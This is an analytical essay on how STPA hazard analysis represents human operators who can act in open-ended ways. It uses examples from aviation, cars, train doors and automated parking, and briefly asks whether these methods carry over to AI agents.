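# How STPA Hazard Analyses Treat Human Operators Who Can Act in Open-Ended Ways, and Whether This Is a Precedent for AI Agents

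## STPA and the question of open-ended operators

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out, before an accident, how a system could cause one. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with colleagues, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, cars, nuclear plants, hospitals and the organisations that run them. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that attributes losses to inadequate control. Older methods such as fault tree analysis trace accidents to failures, but under STAMP a loss can also happen when every part works as designed. In their handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines on touchdown. No component broke, but the landing legs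 produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

The STPA Handbook treats a human in the analysis the same way as any other component. This is convenient, but it hides how much more varied human behaviour is. A brake valve has a small set of behaviours, which its engineers know, whereas a pilot, a nurse or a plant manager can improvise, skip steps, find a way round an obstacle, and do things that no analyst thought to write down.

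### The control loop

Every STPA model consists of control loops. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, acts on a process through commands, instructions or decisions, called control actions. The controller uses feedback from the process and other information to form a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process (for a person, analysts usually say "mental model"). A control algorithm then uses those beliefs to select the next control action. This algorithm is code in software, and in a person it is decision-making shaped by training, procedures and past experience.

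A case in the handbook from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz shows why it is better to analyze the whole control loop than a single component. The pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it comes to a stop, but the simulator software left this movement out, so pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than they needed to. An analyst who looked only at the pedals or only at the pilots would have recommended stronger pedals or more training. Adding the missing feedback to the software was a cheaper and better solution.

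Analysts join such loops into a control structure, a diagram with higher authority towards the top. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the automation, and the automation moves the brakes. Downward arrows stand for control actions and upward arrows for feedback. An arrow means only that the design includes a channel for the command. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram does not assume obedience, since pilots may disregard an instruction, sometimes rightly, to prevent a loss that nobody foresaw. A pilot who ignores an instruction is easy to describe because the command is already in the diagram, but it is harder to describe a pilot who does something for which the diagram has no arrow.

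### The four steps, with one driver

The teaching slides in *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) use a car as their example. A driver who can press the brake is enough to show the whole procedure.

Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, here death or serious injury. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. For the car, one hazard is that the vehicle does not maintain a safe distance from nearby objects. Analysts leave causes out of the wording so that it applies equally to a leaking brake line and a sleeping driver. They then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the vehicle must maintain a safe distance.

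The second step is to draw the control structure. The driver goes at the top and the car below. The arrow down is labeled "brake", and the arrow up shows what the driver sees of the road and feels of the car's deceleration. In a larger system, analysts first assign each controller responsibilities, which are the things it must do so that the constraints hold, and then derive the control actions from them. In Leveson and Thomas's example of an aircraft's brakes, the crew must monitor the automatic brake controller and disable it if it malfunctions, so they need a power-off command and an indication of faults so they know when to use it.

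In the third step, analysts examine each control action for unsafe control actions (UCAs). They look for contexts in which any of four possibilities would lead to a hazard: the controller does not provide the action, provides it, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Thomas's example for the driver is not braking while a forward collision is imminent. The context matters because neither braking nor not braking is unsafe in itself. Analysts also turn this UCA into a constraint: the driver must brake when a forward collision is imminent.

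The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why the UCA would occur. Suppose the car ahead has stopped but its brake lights are broken, so the driver believes it is still moving and does not brake. The driver's process model is wrong because feedback is missing, and one possible remedy is a collision warning. Analysts also look for scenarios in which the controller acts correctly but the action has no effect, such as when the driver brakes in time but the brakes fail.

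### Where the list runs out

The third step amounts to filling in a table with a row for each control action and four cells in each row. A cell may hold no UCA, one or several. In Thomas's model of a car with adaptive cruise control, the driver acts on the car directly in four ways (brake, accelerate, steer, shift), which makes sixteen cells, and the cruise control buttons add further rows. Such a table can in principle cover every output of a piece of software, because engineers specified the outputs. For a person, it covers the channels that the design provides, but the action repertoire, meaning what the person can do, has no fixed end. In another slide deck, Thomas (2020) lists the control actions of a pilot as pitch, throttle, roll and "Etc." The abbreviation saves space on the slide, but nobody could write out the full list for a real pilot.

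Incompleteness alone is a weak objection. Harrington (2025), in the MIT thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, grants that no model will represent a system entirely and that analysts should aim for an acceptable and useful one. Omissions matter if they conceal hazards, and whether they do depends on the form the operator's open-endedness takes. There are at least three such forms.

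The plainest case is an action the analysis doesn't list. If the UCA table lists braking, accelerating, steering and shifting, it has no row for a driver getting out while the car is still in gear. That action can still enter the analysis as the context of a listed one, as in Thomas's example of a UCA in which the driver does not shift to Park before exiting the vehicle. Designers can also make the car safe against it. In earlier slides, Thomas (2018) contrasts a gear lever that the US road safety regulator criticised for giving drivers poor feedback with a similar lever from Audi, where software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out. Both solutions work well, but both depend on someone having thought of drivers getting out. A driver who climbs into the back seat to reach a crying child has neither a row nor a context until an analyst thinks of it.

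Openness can also sit inside a listed action. Harrington models a physician treating a patient, and the physician's only control action is "provide treatment". She sets out a selection of six UCAs for it:

- treating a patient who needs no treatment
- treating a condition the patient does not have
- not treating a patient who needs it
- treating too late
- continuing after the condition has eased
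- stopping before it has

These specify whether to treat, for what, when and for how long, but not which treatment to give, and "treatment" covers every drug, dose and operation. Analysts can check a brake command for too much force, too little, or force in the wrong direction because braking varies along a scale. Treatments do not, and neither do a manager's instructions. A broad label like "provide treatment" leaves fewer actions off the list, but the four-way check is less informative when one label covers so many different actions. Splitting the label into drugs and procedures would make each row more informative but bring back the risk of missing one.

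A person may also use a listed action for a purpose the analyst did not foresee, as when a driver taps the brake to flash the lights at someone following too closely. The purpose matters less in the third step, because a UCA describes conditions in the world, not the operator's motives. One UCA in the handbook is that the crew powers off the brake controller when anti-skid braking is needed and the braking system is working normally. That wording covers both a crew that misreads a fault and a crew that hopes a restart will clear an irritating message. The purpose does matter in the fourth step. Analysts who cannot think why anyone would switch off a working brake controller will write no scenario for it, or will write one about misread faults and recommend a clearer fault display, which would not stop a crew trying to clear an irritating message.

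### Work as imagined and work as done

Researchers who study human work described the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done long before STPA existed. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to a French ergonomics text of 1955. Work-as-imagined is the set of assumptions, explicit or not, that people hold about how work should be done, and work-as-done is how someone actually does it, in one case or routinely. Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, because a prescription also assumes an imagined world, one in which working conditions are known and controllable. Makers of computer chips and pharmaceuticals come close to such conditions, at considerable cost. He considers these conditions unattainable in most other industries, including aviation, and perhaps undesirable there.

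He also distinguishes planning your own day from planning other people's work. People who plan their own day notice quickly when the plan stops fitting, and change either the plan or the work, but those who plan for others, at another time and place, get no such correction. An STPA control structure is generally the second kind of plan. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before the design is settled, when changes are still cheap, and at that stage there may be no work-as-done to observe. This is sound engineering advice, but the first list of what operators can do then comes entirely from what designers imagine them doing.

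Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value the two concepts because they allow a comparison of expected and actual work without judging which is right, so the gap should not be read as a list of errors. They also reject forcing actual work to match what was expected. When the usual drug has run out, a patient may get treated only because a nurse departs from the procedure. A hazard analysis that prohibited every unlisted action would therefore remove some of what keeps the system safe. Hollnagel proposes finding out what determines how people do the work and keeping its variability within acceptable limits.

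Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, wanted analysts to stop describing tasks as sequences of actions with occasional human errors and instead model what shapes behaviour: the constraints of the work system, the boundaries of acceptable performance, and the subjective criteria by which people adapt to change. STPA partly does this. It starts from hazards and constraints instead of task steps, and Harrington faults rival methods for starting with task analysis, which suits repetitive work with defined steps but fits managers badly. However, STPA's third step again relies on a list, this time of commands. For example, the constraint that a car must keep a safe distance applies whatever the driver does, including things nobody foresaw, but the search for ways the driver might violate it starts from four named actions.

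The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to pursue a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Designers cannot list every action available to an agent that can write and run its own programs. If analysts of human work have found sound methods for handling this problem, agent developers could borrow them, unless the methods depend on something that people have and agents lack.

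STPA's own texts include instructions on what to record for a human controller, and human factors researchers have extended STPA's model of that controller. Published analyses of pilots, drivers, plant operators, clinicians and managers are better evidence of how STPA treats open-ended operators, because readers can check which actions the analysts listed, how broadly they labelled them and where workarounds appeared. Readers can check the same details in hazard analyses where the controller is an AI agent and compare them with the human cases.

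## What the method's own texts say about listing human control actions

In STPA, the list of what a person can do starts from what that person is supposed to do. Leveson and Thomas show this with an aircraft's wheel brakes. They divide the job of braking between the flight crew, the brakes and a computer, the brake system control unit (BSCU), and give each its own responsibilities. The crew has four, numbered R-5 to R-8:

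- R-5: decide when the aircraft needs braking
- R-6: decide how to brake: with Autobrake (the automatic mode), normally or manually
- R-7: configure the BSCU and Autobrake before braking
- R-8: monitor the braking and, if something malfunctions, disable the BSCU and brake by hand

The control actions follow from these. The crew needs a manual brake command for R-5 and R-6, a way to arm and set the BSCU for R-6 and R-7, and a way to switch it off for R-8.

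An action therefore gets onto the list only if someone decided that the crew would need it. In their tips for reviewers, Leveson and Thomas recommend looking for gaps and conflicts in the responsibilities and checking that the diagram includes every control action those responsibilities require. Reviewers who do this will notice if a crew has a duty but no means of performing it, but they won't notice that a captain could let an off-duty colleague in the cockpit work the brakes, because that isn't anyone's duty. Starting from duties still makes sense for a designer, who has to supply the controls that the job requires.

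### Broad labels and vague labels

One control action can stand for many smaller ones. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with a broad action, such as a climb manoeuvre, instead of listing every button, switch and lever in the cockpit. Analysts can refine it into pitch and thrust commands later, when they know more about the design. Thomas (2013) does the same in his MIT dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, where a pilot's "execute passing maneuver" covers programming the autopilot, talking to the copilot and other smaller actions. If analysts solve a problem at the level of the manoeuvre, they may not need to look at the smaller actions.

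Leveson and Thomas warn against labelling an arrow simply "Commands" when analysts know what type of command it carries. They also want labels to name a function instead of a piece of hardware, so "BSCU power on/off" is better than "BSCU button". A broad label such as "Climb" is still usable because analysts know what the command does to the aircraft and can work out when that would be dangerous, which they can't do with "Commands".

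Functional labels also cover some actions that nobody foresaw. If a pilot pulls a circuit breaker to cut the BSCU's power, that is a new way of performing a listed action, so the existing row applies. *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, a set of teaching slides by Thomas, describes another case. In 1972 a cargo door blew out of a DC-10 in flight, and part of the floor collapsed, severing control cables and hydraulics. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had earlier trained himself to fly with only the engines, and he landed without loss of life. Rows for "climb" and "turn" would have covered what he did. A list of cockpit controls would have included the throttles, but that row would probably have concerned speed. Even the list of functions would have missed some dangers of flying this way, such as the engines' slow response, because analysts look for such dangers along the control paths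 they have drawn.

An analysis can also capture unlisted actions through someone else's commands. The crew controls the aircraft, but air traffic control directs the crew, so in that loop the crew is the controlled process. The diagram does not imply that commands are obeyed, so in the fourth step Leveson and Thomas ask for scenarios in which a controller gives a safe command and the process responds wrongly or not at all. For example, air traffic control might tell a crew to stop short of a runway, and the crew might keep rolling. Analysts can find this scenario without having listed what the crew does instead of stopping. However, this works only for people who take instructions, and only when their actions conflict with one. It will miss an unlisted action by a crew that follows every instruction.

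### One human command in the table

The handbook's worked example of a human control action is the crew's command to power off the BSCU:

| Question | Entry for "Power Off BSCU" |
|---|---|
| Does not giving it cause a hazard? | Yes, when the wheel braking system behaves abnormally |
| Does giving it cause a hazard? | Yes, when the aircraft needs anti-skid braking and the braking system works normally |
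| Can it come too early, too late or out of order? | Yes, if it comes before Autobrake or anti-skid has finished a task that the aircraft needs |
| Can it stop too soon or last too long? | Not applicable |

The last question does not apply because switching off has no duration. If the BSCU stays off for too long, analysts record this under the separate Power On command, which was either not given or given too late.

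Leveson and Thomas's remark about treating humans like other components appears beside this table, and it is fair for the table. Every entry would read the same if a computer operated the switch, because an unsafe control action (UCA) is described in terms of the system's state, and the crew's beliefs are covered in the loss scenarios.

In the example loss scenario for the crew, the braking system misbehaves and a fault indication appears, but the crew leaves the BSCU on because the operating procedures did not tell them to power it off when they saw that indication. This is useful for finding a gap in the procedures. But the crew follows its procedures much as software executes code, even though one would expect a person to look different from a computer in the loss scenarios. A real crew might have switched the unit off anyway.

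Leveson and Thomas don't let analysts count on such initiative. One of their UCAs is that Autobrake applies the brakes during a normal takeoff. They grant that the pilots might notice at once and disable the BSCU, but the UCA stays on the list because STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts therefore deliberately leave out helpful things a crew might do, but omit harmful ones only by oversight.

### What "provably complete" covers

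Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that no other category exists. They don't give the proof there, but one is easy to construct for a single command. In any context, the controller either gives the command or does not. If not giving it leads to a hazard, that belongs in the first row of the table above. If the controller gives it, the command starts at some moment and, unless it is a one-off like Power Off, ends at some moment. The two rows on timing and duration cover hazards from starting or ending at the wrong moment. Any other hazard must come from giving the command in that context at all, or from giving it with the wrong settings, and both count as "providing causes hazard".

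In his dissertation, Thomas needs only two types, provided and not provided, because he moves timing into the context. For example, he rewrites "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" as "captures it while its thrusters are on". Similarly, a pilot who passes another aircraft "too late" passes after the clearance has expired. The timing categories are therefore logically unnecessary, but Thomas keeps them because they help analysts find more hazards. The method's history supports this. Early applications of STPA did not ask about actions applied too long, and the question became part of the method only in 2011, after his procedure had uncovered hazardous control actions that earlier analysts had missed, even though those actions had always belonged under "provided".

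The claim is also about one command at a time. Each command on a controller's list gets four questions, which together cover every way that command can be unsafe. Suppose a crew has five listed brake commands, which makes 20 questions. If the crew can also do three relevant things that nobody listed, 12 more questions will go unasked, and the table with 20 cells will still look complete. Software that does only what its engineers specified has no unlisted actions, but nobody can say how many a person has. The proof doesn't help with this because it starts from a command that is already on the list.

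The method has some protection against mistakes in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas note that if analysts mistakenly draw a control action as feedback, they will find the same scenarios in the next step, when they ask what happens if that feedback is missing or late. This works because the mislabeled arrow is still in the diagram, so it can't help with an action the analysts left out.

### Thomas's formal version

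Thomas defines an unsafe control action by four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co). SC is the source controller, which may be a human or a machine. T is the type, either provided or not provided. CA is the control action, and Co is the context. For "the train door controller opens the doors while the train is moving", SC is the door controller, T is "provided", CA is "open doors", and Co is "the train is moving". CA must come from 𝒞𝒜(SC), the set of actions that the controller can provide. The combination counts as hazardous only if it can cause one of the hazards the analysts have defined.

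Because contexts consist of variables and values, a program can generate every combination. In Thomas's example, the door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), and the context has four variables with two values each: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform and whether someone is in the doorway. This gives 16 contexts and 128 combinations (2 types × 4 commands × 16 contexts). Engineers then remove the combinations that are not hazardous. Thomas argues that they never need to add any, because the program's output already includes all the hazardous control actions.

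That is only true if 𝒞𝒜(SC), which the program takes as an input, is complete. Thomas gets this set from the control structure and considers control actions "not difficult to identify". He puts his effort into the contexts, which he thinks analysts are more likely to overlook. This is reasonable for software, but he also says the results for the train doors apply whether a human or a program ends up operating them. Opening the doors of a moving train is equally dangerous whether a guard or software does it, but a guard can also wedge a door open with a boot, or signal the driver to leave before everyone is clear. Neither action is among the 128 combinations, so for a guard, engineers would have to add entries as well as remove them.

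Thomas had made a similar complaint about a rival method, fault tree analysis, in a 2012 report under the same title for Sandia National Laboratories. He wrote that it gives little guidance on how to identify faults, so many finished fault trees omit important events. His example is a tree for aircraft collision avoidance that left out the possibility of an air traffic controller not noticing an alert. STPA gives much better guidance on what can go wrong with a known command, but it offers little beyond a human controller's responsibilities to help analysts identify that person's commands.

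The train example also shows unlisted human actions making a system safer. Thomas looks for conflicts, which are contexts where giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous. One possible conflict is when a train has left the platform with someone caught in a door. Opening the door might drop the passenger onto the track, but keeping it closed leaves them trapped. For his example, Thomas assumes that the door should stay closed, and he suggests alerting a crew member to assist. He doesn't specify what the crew member should do, and probably couldn't, since it depends on what is caught and how. The door controller can be limited to four commands partly because someone on board can take actions that aren't on a list.

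### Actions that no engineer would include

Leveson and Thomas require a context for every UCA. They reason that engineers would never include a control action in the design if it were always unsafe. This is a sound assumption about buttons and switches, because nobody knowingly builds a switch that is dangerous every time someone uses it. Any existing switch must therefore have some safe use, and the analyst's job is to find the unsafe uses.

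It doesn't carry over to everything a person can do, because engineers don't choose a person's actions. Engineers can prevent a program from performing an action by leaving it out, but that doesn't stop a person from doing it. This difference matters more than whether the action is always unsafe. Bypassing a safety switch, for example, is dangerous while the machine is live but may be routine for a technician who has disconnected the power.

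An example in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) shows that STPA can protect people even when the analysis doesn't list the dangerous action. A door encloses a high-energy power source, and an automatic controller has to cut the power when someone opens the door. The diagram gives the human operator two control actions, opening the door and closing it, but does not include reaching inside, which is the dangerous action. The table of hazardous behaviour has rows only for the automatic controller's commands, Power on and Power off. The door appears there as context, for instance in "power not turned off when door opened". The resulting constraint is that the power must be off whenever the door is not completely closed. Because this constraint applies to the equipment, it protects anyone who reaches in, and nobody had to list their possible reasons. The protection ends if an operator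 makes the controller register an open door as closed, an action that also has no row in the table.

STPA can also find human actions that the designers did not anticipate, provided those actions pass through an interface. Leveson describes a fictional but realistic missile defence system that treats a radar track as active until one of three criteria shows that the threat is over. Operators can switch off any of the criteria, but the designers had not considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three. No track would ever become inactive, and after an accidental "weapons free" command the system would immediately send the command that enables firing, even with no threat present. Three on/off criteria have only eight possible settings, so analysts can check them all. Leveson's solution is to fix the software, because if operators were simply told not to switch off all three,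 safety would depend on their never making that mistake.

### Too little, too much or the wrong way

Some commands include a setting, such as the amount of braking the BSCU commands. Leveson and Thomas therefore distinguish three cases that may arise under "providing causes hazard": contexts where the command is never safe, contexts where the amount is insufficient or excessive, and contexts where the direction is wrong. Their examples for the BSCU include too little braking after landing and asymmetrical braking that turns the aircraft.

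A setting can be called insufficient or excessive only if its possible values are ordered. If *p* is the amount of braking and the safe range after landing runs from *a* to *b*, then braking is insufficient when *p* < *a* and excessive when *p* > *b*. Similarly, calling a direction wrong requires an axis, such as left and right. Speeds and rates of descent fit this scheme well.

The crew's own responsibility R-6 asks it to choose between Autobrake, normal braking and manual braking, and none of these is a larger or smaller amount of another. Analysts can still handle this choice, because Leveson and Thomas allow the context of a UCA to include the setting. With only three modes, they can ask when each would be unsafe. The scheme is much less useful for a physician's treatments or a manager's instructions, where the options are many and have no order.

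### People who change how they decide

In her book, Leveson agrees with the handbook that analysts can treat humans like automated components when identifying hazardous control actions. She adds that it is much harder to explain why a human would take such an action. With software, analysts can at least examine the algorithm. People who supervise automation need a model of the automation as well as the process, and either model can be wrong.

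Leveson then writes, crediting Thomas, that automated systems have control algorithms that are basically static, apart from occasional updates, while people change theirs in response to feedback and new goals. Thomas's example is cruise control. A simple version sets the throttle in proportion to the difference between desired and current speed, or *u* = *k*(*v*<sub>desired</sub> − *v*<sub>current</sub>). Engineers choose this rule using their model of the vehicle and the road. Human drivers also have a rough model of how the car responds to the accelerator, but they adjust their driving when the road is icy or the car's performance changes, and according to whether they want to obey the speed limit or arrive on time.

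People also experiment. Drivers may try a rental car's brakes and steering before getting on a highway, and operators who suspect a fault may test the system to diagnose it. Leveson considers less successful actions a natural part of the search for better performance. She also notes that the procedures operators receive reflect the designers' model of the system, which may no longer match the real one. Automated controllers can't depart from that model in the same way, because engineers must design them to a single set of requirements.

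Leveson concludes that, because nobody can redesign people and training has limited effect, designers should use the hazard analysis to identify worst-case human behaviour and design the rest of the system to cope with it. This makes the list of human actions more important, since designers can only prepare for behaviour that the analysis has identified or that a general constraint on the equipment happens to cover. She also thought engineers needed better tools for including humans in hazard analyses. In a draft of the *STPA Primer*, the contents page marks the section on extensions for human factors as "incomplete".

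### How far the two accounts agree

The two texts appear compatible. Leveson divides STPA into two main steps, first identifying hazardous control actions and then finding how they could occur. She treats people like machines in the first step but not in the second. The handbook's remark about treating humans like other components accompanies a UCA table, which belongs to the first step. For the loss scenarios, Leveson and Thomas allow for decision-making that depends on training and experience, and for control algorithms that become inadequate over time.

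This division of labour works as long as people only change how they use the listed actions. For example, braking with another car close behind is dangerous whether the driver is testing a rental car's brakes or has seen a deer. The UCA records the command and the situation, so it stays valid when drivers change their habits or goals.

Listing control actions works less well when people learn to do something new. McCormick's practice with the engines changed when he used the throttles and also gave him another way to fly the aircraft. If experimentation can add to the actions a person can take, it affects the first step as well as the second. The list for a person can then become outdated without any change to the design, whereas a program's outputs stay the same until someone changes the program. Leveson does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from her account of how people learn.

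Updating the analysis would help. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as iterative, and an analysis can start with one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Leveson wants analysts to revisit it whenever someone plans a change to the design and after every accident or incident. She criticises the Space Shuttle programme because its standard required a new look at hazards only when a design was new or had changed, not when something unexpected happened in flight. But an operator can discover a new way of working without changing the design, and if it works, there will be no incident to investigate. The remaining opportunity to update the analysis is the audits that Leveson recommends during operation, which check whether its assumptions still hold, for example that operators know what a warning light means and why they must not open the door while it is on. To discover new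 actions, auditors would also have to watch what operators do.

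## Extended models of the human controller

Between 2010 and 2017, four of Leveson's students at MIT wrote theses that gave STPA a more detailed account of the person in the control loop. Their complaints about the method were similar. France, in *Engineering for humans* (2017), credits STPA with making analysts look for the conditions behind an "error", but finds that it does little to help them understand why people behave as they do. Most of the additions therefore belong to the fourth step, where analysts write loss scenarios. An unlisted action has to enter the analysis earlier, when analysts draw the control structure or fill in the UCA table. Better explanations could still help analysts find unlisted actions if explaining one action leads them to think of others.

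### Guidewords, affordances and a longer chain

In the first of the four theses, *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, Stringfellow (2010) argues that even a system designed to be safe will drift into high-risk operation as demands for performance grow and goals shift. She thought existing methods for analysing people and organisations were at best elaborate ways to classify errors, not prevent them. Her method, SHOW, supplies guidewords, which are short prompts that analysts apply to individual controllers, to organisations and to the control structure as a whole. She also describes factors that recur in accidents, such as badly assigned roles, missing or late feedback, local optimisation and optimistic judgements of risk.

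Stringfellow used the guidewords to analyse the loss of a Predator unmanned aircraft at Nogales, Arizona, and compared SHOW with three other accident analysis methods. She also applied SHOW to hazard analysis, which is a harder test because analysts have to anticipate what people might do, while accident investigators usually know what people did and only have to explain it. A prompt about local optimisation may lead an analyst to ask which shortcuts would save a crew time, but the analyst still has to know the work well enough to think of them.

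In *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014), Thornberry drew on ecological psychology, which studies how people perceive and act in their surroundings. He sorted the causes of unsafe human control into five categories, two of them new. The first is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, which distinguishes a pilot who misses a signal from one who sees it but misreads it. The second is the "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible for someone able to take it, such as pulling a handle. Thornberry also rewrote three of the five categories around process states, the properties of the system and environment that make a control action safe or unsafe. He thinks the resulting method applies equally well to an automated controller.

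Thornberry applied his categories to the In-Trail Procedure, a manoeuvre in which an aircraft climbs or descends past the altitude of another aircraft on the same route. He extended an existing STPA analysis of the procedure to see what the categories added. With them he found further causal factors and, in his words, "new instances of specific unsafe control actions". If he means actions that the earlier analysis had not identified, the categories helped to find unsafe control actions as well as to explain their causes.

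*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) returned to the In-Trail Procedure with a longer chain of stages inside the controller, called STPA-RC. Analysts ask whether the information was available and whether the controller detected it, then examine the process model, the control algorithm and "action generation". Montes also added outside influences from the design of equipment for human use and from the organisation, including its policies. "Action generation" comes after the control algorithm, which suggests that it concerns carrying out a choice more than improvising or coming up with options.

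Montes, an Air Force flight test engineer, then applied STPA to a flight test project. Testing gives analysts an early chance to compare what they imagined crews would do with what crews do. He compared the STPA safety plan with the traditional kind and surveyed test professionals about STPA's usefulness for planning tests. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about his model of the controller.

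### A driver who does not brake

France wanted engineers to use her method, Engineering for Humans. When she wrote, no earlier extension was both widely accepted and easy to apply. She also meant the method to give engineers and human factors specialists a common framework for discussion. It reflects a trade-off that Thomas (2018) describes in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*. A richer model of people captures more, but engineers find it harder to learn and use.

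The model's three parts are updating the process model, the process model itself, and devising a control action. France sorts the driver's beliefs into those about the state of the process, those about how the process behaves, and those about the environment. France's case was an automated parking system. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a collaboration between General Motors and MIT that included France and Thomas, works through one UCA in five steps.

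Analysts first identify an unsafe control action (UCA): the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer does not react to an obstacle.

Second, they pick out what the driver would have to know in order to brake. There are three variables:

- whether the parking system is enabled or disabled
- whether its computer is reacting appropriately
- whether an obstacle is on a collision path

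Third, they look for flaws in the driver's beliefs about these variables. The driver may think the system is on when it is off, or think that it is reacting properly and will brake by itself. The driver may also not know about the obstacle, or may know about it without realising that the car is heading for it. Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who knows they don't know and so may check. With three variables and three possible answers to each ("yes", "no" or "don't know"), there are 27 combinations of belief, only one of which is entirely correct. So once analysts have chosen the variables, they can search the driver's beliefs exhaustively, which they can't do with the driver's actions.

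Fourth, the extended models cover how the driver came to hold the wrong belief. If the parking system has switched itself off, the driver may not have noticed, in which case a more conspicuous signal would help. Or the driver may have noticed the change without understanding what it meant, in which case a clearer signal would help. Thomas adds a third possibility, that the driver briefly grabbed the steering wheel and did not realise that this turned the system off.

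Strictly speaking, these scenarios belong to a related UCA, in which the driver does not take over after the parking system has disengaged. They don't fit the UCA they are meant to explain, because a car whose parking system has switched off is no longer parking itself. An analyst who notices this can add a new UCA to the table, although its command is still "brake".

Fifth, they assume that the driver's beliefs are all correct and ask why the driver still wouldn't brake. Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know the brake works while the system is on, may decide to disable the system instead, or may still be waiting for the system to act. To find such reasons, analysts consider whether the driver knows which controls are available, what else the driver could do, and what other goals the driver has.

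This last step is the main improvement on the basic method. An analyst who stops after identifying false beliefs will recommend better displays, which would not help a driver who sees the obstacle and is waiting for the car to stop. Thomas cites the Volvo XC60, which came with automatic city braking as standard but with pedestrian detection only as a $3,000 option. Even with the option, the car in his example would probably not have stopped, because its driver was accelerating. A driver who expected it to stop for people would have been wrong about which features the car had and when they worked.

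France compared four designs of the parking system, each of which automates more than the one before. Green and colleagues give the number of UCAs for each:

| | Level 1 | Level 2a | Level 2b | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the car takes over | Steering | Also braking | Also shifting and acceleration | Also watching for obstacles |
| Driver UCAs | 42 | 41 | 38 | 44 |
| Computer UCAs | 5 | 13 | 28 | 28 |
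| Total | 47 | 54 | 66 | 72 |

The driver's count of unsafe control actions (UCAs) hardly changes, even though the Level 3 car does all the parking work itself, so automation leaves analysts with about as much human behaviour to examine as before. The counts don't show that Level 3 is more dangerous, because they cover the ways something could go wrong, not how often it would. Between neighbouring designs, 30 to 35 of the driver's UCAs stay the same, so engineers can reuse much of an analysis when the design changes.

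Analysts did not use the human model to produce these numbers. They identify UCAs in the first of the five steps, by asking the standard questions about each control action, and reason about beliefs and choices only afterwards.

### Pitch control in a stall

In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the method to a pilot's control of aircraft pitch during stall recovery. They used scenarios from Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. To recover from a stall, a pilot normally has to lower the nose so that air flows smoothly over the wings again. Raising the nose keeps the aircraft stalled. France and Thomas wanted to understand why an unsafe action might seem appropriate to the pilot at the time.

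The known causes of the accident fit the stages of their model well. According to NASA's *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012), the crew did not recognise that the airspeed indication was unreliable, or that the aircraft was approaching a stall and then fully stalled, which are false beliefs about the state of the process. NASA also describes repeated wrong inputs that followed a cascade of prompts from the aircraft's systems, which concern how the crew updated their beliefs. The crew's inability to apply the right recovery controls belongs to the stage of selecting an action. NASA names training and the design of aircraft systems as underlying issues, and a verdict of "pilot error" would have hidden the design problem.

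However, pitch is among the first control actions anyone would list for a pilot. A UCA table made before the accident could easily have included "pilot commands nose up when the aircraft is stalled". The hard part was understanding why a trained pilot would do this, which is the purpose of the extension. The case is therefore good evidence that the method helps explain behaviour, but it can't show whether the method would help analysts find an action they had left out.

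### Four classes of loss scenario

France's questions leave analysts free to write scenarios in any form, and some users of STPA found the fourth step too informal. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, gives it the kind of fixed structure that UCAs already have. For each UCA, analysts write four general scenarios before going into detail. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, illustrates them with the Mars Polar Lander, where the UCA is that the computer shuts off the descent engines while the lander is in the air:

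| Class | General form | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller receives correct information and gives the unsafe command anyway | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts off the engines |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The controller's information does not show the true situation | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown input does not show this |
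| 3. Unsafe execution | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The computer gives no shut-off command, but the lander receives one |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The process does not receive the command but behaves as if it had | No shut-off command arrives, but the engines are off |

The four classes cover every possibility for a given UCA. If the controller gives the command, its information was either adequate (class 1) or inadequate (class 2). If the controller does not give the command, the process either receives it from somewhere else (class 3) or produces the same effect without it (class 4). When the UCA is a failure to give a needed command, analysts reverse the last two classes, so that the controller gives the command but the process does not receive it (class 3) or does not carry it out (class 4).

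Analysts then look for solutions and, where necessary, add design detail to the scenarios. The actual loss of the lander was in class 2. Thomas shows how to find its cause without assuming that anything broke. If the touchdown sensor worked as specified and reported a landing, it must have registered vibration above a set threshold. Analysts can then ask specialists what could shake the legs that hard during the descent, which is a much easier question than what could go wrong with the lander. One answer is that the legs shake when they unfold.

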